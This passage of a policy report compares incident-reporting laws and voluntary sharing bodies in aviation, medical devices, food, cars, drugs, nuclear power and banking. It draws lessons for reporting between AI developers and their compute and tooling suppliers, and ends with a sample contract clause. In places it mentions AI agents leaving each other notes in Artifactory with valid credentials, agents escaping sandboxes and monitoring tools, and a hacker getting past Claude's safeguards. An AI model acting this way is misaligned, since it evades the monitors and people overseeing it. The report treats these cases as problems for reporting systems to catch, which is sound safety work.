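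Most of these duties fall on companies that hold a certificate or approval, according to *AMC 20-8A Occurrence reporting* (2020), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). The regulator can therefore withdraw the certificate or approval of a firm that hides a fault. AI developers do not generally hold a comparable licence.

There is little evidence on compliance. *145.A.60 — Occurrence reporting*, from the maintenance training company Sofema, calls under-reporting the most significant gap. It says mechanics sometimes fear blame or fail to recognise a reportable fault, but gives no figures.

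### Medical devices

US hospitals have less to report than airlines do. The Food and Drug Administration's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains that a hospital must report a death to both the agency and the manufacturer, but normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. It need not report a malfunction that harmed nobody, even if the same fault would probably kill someone next time. If an infusion pump stops and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer may never find out.

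Medical device rules make the required reports fairly easy to write. A hospital must include what it reasonably knows but does not have to investigate further, according to FindLaw's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?* Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm. The regulation also defines an identifier that shows a device's model and, often, its batch or serial number.

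Even so, many health workers don't report problems with devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered harm or another adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys with widely varying results, and they don't measure compliance with US law. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that only 2% of intensive care nurses at one Saudi hospital could name the national reporting system, although more than 66% had experienced technical or user errors with devices.

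US hospitals' duty to report dates from a 1990 law, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to plan a system in which only a representative sample of hospitals would report. The general rule was still in place in August 2026, according to eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit*.

Manufacturers must pass reports of deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days. When a patient is injured but survives, the FDA therefore depends on the manufacturer to report problems with its own product. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 600,000 of them (13.6%) were late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*.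 Manufacturers sent more than two-thirds of the late reports over six months after learning of the event.

Nearly 30% of adverse event reports for medical devices were late or had missing or invalid dates, according to Schneider (2025), *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* describes all of these reports as late, which is misleading because some of those with missing or invalid dates may have been on time. TechTarget also reports that three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, so targeted enforcement might do more than a shorter deadline for everyone.

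### Food

Under the food registry, the FDA decides whether a company must tell its supplier about a dangerous food. The U.S. Code requires a food company to notify the FDA within 24 hours of determining that a food has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious illness. The FDA can then order the company to notify the food's supplier and buyers. It can also require the supplier to investigate and notify its own supplier, so that the warning reaches the source of the problem. A reference number links the reports.

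A company need not report contamination if it caused the problem itself, found it before transferring the food to anyone else, and corrected the problem or destroyed the food. This exemption does not cover a supplier's mistake. If a bakery finds salmonella in peanut paste from a supplier, it must report the paste to the registry even if it throws all of it away, because other bakeries may have paste from the same batch.

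The law also says that a report is not an admission, though the public can request registry records under freedom of information rules. When the registry opened in 2009, an FDA official said the goal was to reveal contamination before people fell ill, according to Food Safety News' *FDA launches reportable food registry*. It is hard to know how many companies discard a supplier's contaminated food without reporting it, since doing so may leave no sick customers and little paperwork.

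### Ford and Firestone

On 9 August 2000, the tyre maker Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers. The tread could separate from the tyre, and some drivers lost control and rolled their vehicles. By January 2001, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, knew of reports linking Firestone tyres to 148 deaths (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001, *Firestone Tire Recall*, a report for Congress).

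Firestone handled warranty claims for the tyres and Ford handled those for the rest of the car, so a tyre failure would not normally appear in Ford's warranty records. Ford's chief executive, Jac Nasser, told senators that his company did not know of a defect until it "virtually pried the claims data from Firestone's hands" that summer (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Firestone Tire Recall*, 2003). Ford's engineers analysed the data and found what Nasser called conclusive evidence a few days before the recall.

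In this case only the supplier had the data, whereas in AI it is usually only the customer who has it. But the cause was the same as on Amazon's Bedrock service, where the company that deals with the user sees the problem first.

Nasser had an obvious interest in blaming Firestone, and Ford had also received warnings. It had replaced tyres in 16 foreign countries, and senators asked about internal memos from 1998 and 1999 on tread problems abroad. Firestone's executives replied that the two companies, after a joint survey, had blamed extreme conditions in Saudi Arabia, where drivers let air out of their tyres to cross the desert. They also said most of the tyres in Venezuela were a different, locally made product.

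Nasser testified that Ford had asked Firestone to check its American data and that Firestone had reported no problem. But he said Firestone's executives had since acknowledged that there was a significant pattern of tread separations as early as 1998. Asking did not work because Ford could not see the records and had to trust Firestone's reading of them. NHTSA knew even less, having recorded 46 reports of failures among roughly 47 million of the tyres from 1991 to 1999.

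The TREAD Act required manufacturers to give NHTSA "early warning" data, and NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* set out the details in 2002. The data cover deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, and the first quarterly reports were due in August 2003, according to AI Online, a car industry magazine. The Act also raised fines and allowed prison sentences of up to 15 years in some cases.

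But this did not give Ford access to Firestone's claims. NHTSA promises in its *Compendium for Manufacturers of Tires* to keep warranty data and field reports confidential. In 2008 an appeals court rejected tyre makers' argument that the Act kept other early warning data, such as reports of deaths and injuries, from the public, according to Tyrepress' *Court Rule Against Tiremakers in Data Reporting Suit* (2008). Even after that ruling, the Act gave carmakers no right to see their suppliers' warranty records.

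Ford solved the problem by taking over the tyre warranties itself, which Nasser said would give it easy access to tyre performance data, according to Auto Service World. Warranty claims can make up most of the reports about a suspected defect. In a recent NHTSA file on the 2021 Ford Bronco, they accounted for 603 of 664 such reports, while only six were complaints that owners had sent to NHTSA.

Later audits found that NHTSA used the data poorly. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers' early warning reports were complete and accurate, and criticised the agency's statistical methods. The audit followed NHTSA's failure to spot a deadly ignition switch defect in General Motors cars. That year, Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties, partly because it had not reported 1,729 deaths and injuries over about 11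 years. NHTSA did not notice the missing reports for most of that time.

### More reports are not the same as fewer injuries

There is some evidence that laws increase reporting. *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India* describes a marked rise in reports after new rules took effect in 2017. India also made reporting easier at about that time, so the law may not explain the whole rise. From its start in 2015 to October 2019, the programme received just over 1,900 reports, a small number for a country of India's size.

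Evidence that the laws prevent harm is much weaker. The best example is a later recall of Firestone's Steeltex tyres, which investigators had linked to five deaths. According to F&I and Showroom, early warning data prompted NHTSA's investigation, and Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency, called the case an "immediate payoff" of the early warning system. But complaints or lawsuits might have led to a recall anyway.

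Aviation has become far safer during the decades that airlines have had to report faults. Engines, training and navigation also improved, and pilots and mechanics report many hazards voluntarily, so the safety record does not show how much the legal duty to report contributed. The REACH inspections checked whether companies followed the rules but did not measure whether fewer workers fell ill.

A rising number of reports can even be a bad sign, because more products may be failing. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) reports that researchers writing alongside the study of late device reports wanted regulators to search routine health records for signs of harm instead of relying mainly on reports. In AI, a regulator or supplier could similarly look for faults in operating data. This wouldn't depend on developers reporting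 failures, but it would give outsiders far more access.

### How AI information compares

The better-designed duties share three features. The report concerns a product that the recipient can identify, such as a numbered aircraft part or a batch of food. The recipient can repair the product, withdraw it or change the instructions for using it. A regulator also receives the report, so the recipient cannot easily ignore it. Article 34 of REACH and the US rule on injuries that patients survive both lack the third feature.

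| Kind of AI information | Can the supplier identify its product? | Can the supplier repair it? | Is there a regulator to copy in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | **Yes,** by chip model or software version | **Yes** | **Sometimes,** mainly for security flaws |
| Threat indicator | **No.** It identifies a person or account | **No,** but a cloud can suspend the account | **Partly.** Police or a cybersecurity agency could take it |
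| Misuse case | **Rarely.** The model is usually the only product involved | **Rarely,** though it may be able to improve its safety advice | **Rarely** |
| Model failure | **Only if** its component contributed | **Only if** its component contributed | **Yes,** if the harm is serious enough |
| Near miss | **Yes,** if its product failed or nearly failed | **Often** | **Rarely** |

These laws fit component faults best, and the aviation rule is the closest model. If a similar rule had covered AI developers and their software suppliers, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell both JFrog and a regulator about the flaw it identified in Artifactory in July 2026. It told JFrog in about one day. A rule like the one for hospitals would not have required a report, because nobody died or was seriously injured.

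Recognising the fault may take longer than reporting it. A cracked bracket is easy to see, but Anthropic had to work out why Claude was sometimes choosing the wrong words before it could blame Google's compiler. Medical software may have a similar problem. Only 215 of 5.1 million US device reports from 2015 to 2019 concerned products classed as software, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. The low count could mean that such software rarely causes harm, few such products were in use, or doctors do not realise when software is at fault.

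The US device rules also treat a hospital as aware of an event once any of its medical staff know of it, even if management does not. A similar rule for AI would have made it harder for OpenAI to rely on its leaders not having grasped what a team saw in late May. But such a rule cannot ensure that a busy employee recognises an event or knows where to report it, as the survey of Saudi nurses suggests.

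REACH is a better model when a supplier's product works as designed but its safety advice proves inadequate. A duty like the one in Article 34 could have required OpenAI to tell JFrog that its advice on managing credentials had not stopped agents from leaving each other notes in Artifactory. JFrog could then have sent every customer new advice, just as a chemical manufacturer sends out a new data sheet. The same approach could cover some misuse cases, such as fraudsters getting around the abuse controls that a cloud provider recommends.

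The food registry suggests a sensible limit on reporting near misses. A developer that catches and fixes its own mistake would not have to tell anyone, but it would have to report a weakness in a supplier's product even if it caught the problem in time. This would exclude most of the tens of thousands of episodes that AI companies were investigating in September 2026, but keep those that could affect a supplier's other customers. However, developers would have an incentive to classify doubtful cases as their own mistakes.

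When a model fails without a faulty component, the developer is the maker and should receive the report. Under the hospital rule, a deployer would report to OpenAI or Anthropic, not to Nvidia. Threat indicators fit none of these laws well, because the supplier has no defective product to repair and the criminal can change accounts long before a deadline of 10 working days, like the one for hospitals. These indicators are therefore most useful if security teams can exchange them within hours.

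## Contracts and shared reporting bodies in other industries

Carmakers, airlines, nuclear plants and banks exchange failure data or warnings that no law obliges them to share. Some do it through contracts with suppliers and partners. Others use a shared body that hides who reported a problem, looks for patterns and passes on warnings. These arrangements can cover information that reporting laws leave out, but they depend on companies choosing to join.

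### Warranty data and recall costs

When a car breaks down under warranty, the dealer repairs it and bills the carmaker, so the carmaker usually learns of the fault before the company that made the part. Carmakers send suppliers data on warranty claims, along with failed parts to test. Suppliers often find nothing wrong, sometimes because the fault appears only when the part is running with the rest of the car. A chipmaker that tests a processor without the developer's code could have the same problem.

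Many contracts also divide the cost of failures. In 2021 LG agreed to cover about $1.9 billion of the roughly $2 billion that General Motors expected to spend on recalling electric cars with faulty LG batteries. Sanyo and Lenovo shared the $17 million cost of recalling 205,000 laptop batteries that could overheat (Chao, 2007, *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains*).

Who pays for a recall affects how hard each company tries to prevent faults. In an invented example, a recall costs 100 and a supplier's part has a 20% chance of causing one. The supplier can cut that chance by x percentage points at a cost of x²/20.

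| Supplier's share of the recall cost | Points it cuts | Cost of its effort | Expected recall cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 5 | 1.25 | 15 | 16.25 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 10 | **15** |

The lowest possible total is 15, and economists call the effort that achieves it "first-best". But if the supplier paid for every recall, including those the carmaker caused, the carmaker would have no financial reason to be careful. The companies therefore need a way to establish who caused a failure.

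In *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts*, Chao, Iravani and Savaskan (2009) modelled a manufacturer and a supplier that can each reduce failures but cannot observe each other's effort. They compared a contract in which the companies share costs after selectively investigating the causes of failures with one in which they investigate fully and share part of the cost. Both contracts can produce first-best effort, but selective investigation yields higher profits for the manufacturer and for the supply chain as a whole.

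The manufacturer may also not know how reliable the supplier's product is. Chao and colleagues found that offering the supplier a menu of contracts lowers the manufacturer's cost of not knowing this and improves the product. The supplier's choice of contract can reveal what it knows about its own quality.

The model assumes that the fault is already known and a recall is under way, so it predicts how hard companies will work to prevent faults, not whether they will disclose them. But a customer that can recover its costs has a reason to report a fault, like the developer in the earlier example that would report one for a payment of slightly more than 2.

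AWS's standard cloud terms already offer credits when a service is unavailable for too long, but the customer has to claim them and supply evidence. The credits cover only outages, so a customer would get none for a chip that produces wrong answers without reporting an error. Extending the credits to such faults would lead to disputes about the cause. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's new code triggered a bug that was already in Google's compiler, so each company could have blamed the other.

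### Drug safety agreements

Drug companies exchange safety data because regulators hold one company responsible for reporting a medicine's side effects. In the EU, this is the marketing authorisation holder, the company with permission to sell the drug. It normally has 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect, and that period can start when one of its contractual partners hears about it. If a distributor takes a doctor's call and forwards the details two weeks later, the holder has one day left.

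The holder therefore makes its partners sign a safety data exchange agreement. The agreement typically gives them a few days at most to pass on a serious case, names the people to contact and specifies who will report to each authority. The partners also regularly compare lists of cases to catch any missing reports. Inspectors can ask to see the agreements, so it is hard for companies to avoid signing them.

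These agreements can pass on only what someone has reported, so a deadline for the distributor doesn't help when a doctor doesn't report a side effect. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir put the median rate of unreported side effects at 94%.

The same mechanism could work in AI, but information would flow to whichever company the law holds responsible. Under the EU AI Act, Anthropic must report serious incidents involving its most capable models, so it has a reason to require AWS to report Bedrock incidents to it. AWS is not responsible for Claude's failures, so it has less reason to demand information about them from Anthropic. A law that made cloud providers responsible for criminals' use of their servers would give them a reason to demand more, and they could then require warnings from the developers that rent from them.

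### Aviation reports without names

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details, then remove anything that could identify the person. They date-stamp the part of the form that carries the name, return it to the reporter and keep no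 copy.

That slip can protect a pilot from punishment. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within 10 days, acted inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

ASRS has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, which may be an airport, the FAA or an aircraft's manufacturer. A supplier can therefore hear about a near miss without learning which airline had it. The number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own published incidents, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026).

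An AI version could take reports from employees as well as companies. A member of the OpenAI team that saw agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 could have told a neutral body, which could have warned JFrog. AI engineers have no licence to lose, but they would need protection from their employers and confidentiality agreements. Anonymity would also be harder to provide because there are only a few frontier developers, whereas thousands of pilots fly similar routes. An unusual escape might identify the company even if the report didn't name it.

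### Pooled airline data

The FAA and the aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to find hazards that no single airline would notice. Airlines contribute data from flight recorders and voluntary reports from their crews. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, combines the data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare itself with the average but not with a named competitor, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data for punishment.

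More than 40 airlines, which together operate nearly all US commercial flights, have joined. Suppliers have been less involved. In the mid-2010s an FAA fact sheet listed 46 airlines but only two manufacturers. The protections also limited how widely the results could be used. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors had little access to the results.

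AI developers could pool records of how often agents get around a particular sandbox or monitoring tool, and the tool's maker could see the total. But an average hides each developer's figure only if enough developers contribute. If two contribute and the average is 6 escapes per thousand runs, the one that had 4 can work out that the other had 8. With 40 contributors, the same calculation would reveal very little about any one of them. A pool of five or six developers would probably have to give its results to suppliers without letting the developers see them.

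### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, urged the company to send clearer instructions to its other customers. The company still had not sent them by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made a similar mistake.

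After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which tells every plant about significant events at the others. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to it, and suppliers can take part too. About every two years, INPO also sends each plant an inspection team that includes experts from other plants.

INPO keeps its ratings from the public so that staff will speak frankly, but it discusses them with the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the others, who know that one bad accident could close all their plants. Ratings also affect plants' premiums at the industry's mutual insurer.

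INPO can apply stronger pressure. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before regulators found that operators had slept on duty and shut the plant in 1987. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and two senior executives soon left.

The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but so did tougher regulation and better equipment. INPO also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor vessel's lid.

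The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is the nearest AI counterpart to INPO, but the Forum has announced nothing like INPO's inspections, ratings or link to insurance. Nuclear companies had two other advantages. Most sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by helping each other, and INPO's advice had the backing of a regulator that could shut down a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, although a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them.

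### How banks exchange warnings

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001) lets US financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. A bank that receives money from a suspicious account at another bank can ask that bank what it knows. Both must first register with the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN. They must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to close an account. In return, the law protects them from lawsuits over the sharing.

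Several thousand institutions have registered, a minority of those eligible, and registering doesn't commit a bank to sharing anything. FinCEN issued guidance in 2020 to reassure banks that they could share suspicions without proof of a crime. There is little public evidence of how much crime the exchanges have stopped.

This is a good model for threat indicators. A developer that suspects a customer of using stolen cloud keys could ask the cloud provider whether the logins look normal, and the provider could reply without sending the whole account file. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already protects much of this sharing, but with a register, each security team would also know whom to call.

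Banks share information about computer attacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which was founded in 1999 and has about 5,000 member firms in some 75 countries. Members can submit warnings anonymously and label them to show how far recipients may pass them on. When attackers repeatedly knocked US banks' websites offline in 2012 and 2013, the banks used FS-ISAC to exchange details of the attacks, so those hit later could prepare. But smaller banks mostly read what large ones send, so the number of members can overstate how many contribute.

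A sharing system can also shrink quickly. According to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the number of indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor stopped using it. In *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the inspector general found that the agency had no final plan for the system once the 2015 Act expired. An AI body with only five or six large contributors would be even more vulnerable to losing one.

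### The missing AI ISAC

The US government's planned AI ISAC does not appear to exist yet. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for three agencies, including DHS, to create one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that government and industry were still discussing in February 2026 how to set it up without duplicating existing groups. The center had not launched by early December.

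The White House's AI task force discussed reporting standards for developers on 12 November but, according to Campus Technology, announced no new requirement. Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, the DHS agency with the most experience of this kind of information sharing, was missing from public discussions of the task force.

In June a presidential order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a narrower body, a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) calls it Gold Eagle and said in July that it had begun receiving and ranking flaws. Participants include AI developers and companies that run essential services, but the government did not name the developers, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold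 Eagle could have handled the flaws in Artifactory, but it was not designed for misuse cases or for agents that leave each other notes with valid credentials.

The planned ISAC might not include suppliers either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that the ISAC in the Action Plan is for critical industries that use AI, not for the companies that develop it. They propose an ISAC that would admit five frontier developers, US security agencies and four data centre operators: AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Companies would share incident reports and new attack methods, and the agencies would share what they know about the attackers.

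This is the most useful of the ISAC proposals for compute providers, since AWS could learn about stolen keys directly. But it leaves out chipmakers and tooling providers such as JFrog, and it focuses on attacks against AI systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a scammer who pays for an account. Three of the four data centre operators belong to companies with rival models. Having the FBI and the National Security Agency as members could bring better intelligence but might make companies wary of sharing information, as pilots were wary of reporting to the FAA.

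Banerjee and Aarne want DHS to create a safe harbour for sharing information about attacks specific to machine learning. A department cannot normally exempt companies from antitrust law on its own, so Congress would probably have to act. DHS has recently offered less protection. It dismantled an earlier forum for government and industry in March 2025, and the replacement omits the old forum's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

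*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked better information and incident sharing as their second most important priority for AI security. The paper favours an AI ISAC or similar body that would cover near misses and AI-specific failures as well as attacks, but warns that the body's database would itself be an attractive target. It gives no figures for its claim that ISACs have proved effective in other industries, and the banks' record suggests that membership alone is a poor measure of success.

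It might be easier to extend a body that already works than to create a new one, because it would already have members, rules and secure channels. The technology industry's own ISAC argues for this in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, though it has an interest in the outcome. An existing body would still need staff who understand how models fail.

### European proposals

Schnurr suggests an industry-run hub or database for AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity. It would serve competitors as well as companies at different points in the supply chain, so a company that makes sandboxes could join alongside the developers that use them. A standard form would make reports comparable, and the hub would have safeguards to protect trade secrets and security and to comply with competition law.

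The proposal leaves open who would run the hub and why a developer would contribute. ASRS offers pilots relief from penalties, and INPO can embarrass a chief executive. An AI hub would need a similar incentive, such as smaller fines for companies that report promptly. Otherwise it might depend on reports from the public, as most existing AI incident databases do.

Schnurr also proposes that the EU AI Office's voluntary model contract terms classify information by sensitivity. Companies often copy official templates to save legal fees, so a clause added to these terms about warning the supplier could spread widely. But the terms are meant for suppliers of high-risk systems, so they would not automatically apply when Anthropic rents servers to run Claude.

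| Arrangement | Place for compute and tooling providers | Main reason to contribute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned US AI ISAC | Unclear | Warnings from others | Not launched |
| Banerjee and Aarne's ISAC | Four clouds; no chipmakers or tooling providers | Government intelligence and a safe harbour | Proposal |
| Gold Eagle | Possible, but the participants are mostly unnamed | Faster repairs and less duplicated work | Operating, for software flaws only |
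| Schnurr's incident hub | Yes | Not settled | Proposal |
| EU model contract terms | Yes, for high-risk systems | Easier compliance with the AI Act | Optional; the underlying duty starts in December 2027 |

### A sample notice clause

A developer and a cloud provider need not wait for any of these bodies. They could add a clause like this one to their contract:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The developer will notify the provider when it has good reason to believe that (a) a defect in the provider's product has caused, or nearly caused, a serious malfunction or harm, or (b) someone it has banned for serious misuse is also using the provider's services. |
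| **Content** | For a defect: the product version, the time and the steps to reproduce it. For misuse: the address or account involved, the dates, the type of harm and how certain the developer is. The developer will leave out prompts and details of its safeguards unless the provider needs them and the law allows their disclosure. |
| **Deadline** | Three working days for a defect and 24 hours for misuse, unless the police ask for a delay. The provider will reply within five working days to explain what it has done. |
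| **Permitted use** | The provider may use the notice only to repair products, protect customers, preserve records and stop misuse. It may warn others but may not name the developer. |
| **Separation** | Only named security and repair staff may read the notice. Nobody who builds, prices or sells the provider's own AI models may see it. |
| **Audit** | The companies will compare lists of notices every three months. Once a year, an independent auditor will check who opened them and whether the developer sent those it should have. |

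The three-monthly comparison comes from drug safety agreements, and the reply lets the developer see whether its warnings achieve anything.

Google's compiler fault would fall under part (a), even though it was not a security weakness. The three days would start when Anthropic's engineers had good reason to suspect the compiler, not when users first complained. The parties could dispute that date, but a stricter trigger would produce many false alarms. Anthropic would send the compiler version and a short program that reproduces the fault.

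The separation term would need care because it can keep Anthropic's notice from Google's model team but cannot hide the repair. Google's own Gemini models also run on TPUs, so that team would eventually receive the repaired compiler and might guess that another customer had found a problem. This hardly matters for a compiler bug, but repairing a flaw in a safety tool could reveal more.

The test case for misuse is the hacker who used ten AWS servers to search Android apps for passwords and exposed the address of one server. If Anthropic had good reason to think that the banned hacker was still using that server, part (b) would require it to notify AWS within 24 hours. AWS could then look up the hacker's account, find the other nine servers and save the logs before suspending the account. AWS would not need to see the hacker's conversations with Claude or know how the hacker got past Claude's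 safeguards.

The clause would not help if the hacker had rented servers from a small hosting company that had no contract with Anthropic. That company would have to find out through an ISAC or a direct call. The clause also does not require Anthropic to look for server addresses, and a private contract cannot stop a victim from suing either company that signed it.

Anthropic might also refuse part (b). In the earlier example, sending a misuse case left the developer a net 2.8 worse off even with a barrier inside the cloud provider, so Anthropic would want something in return. AWS could promise to tell Anthropic, on the same terms, whenever it suspends a Claude user on Bedrock for serious misuse.
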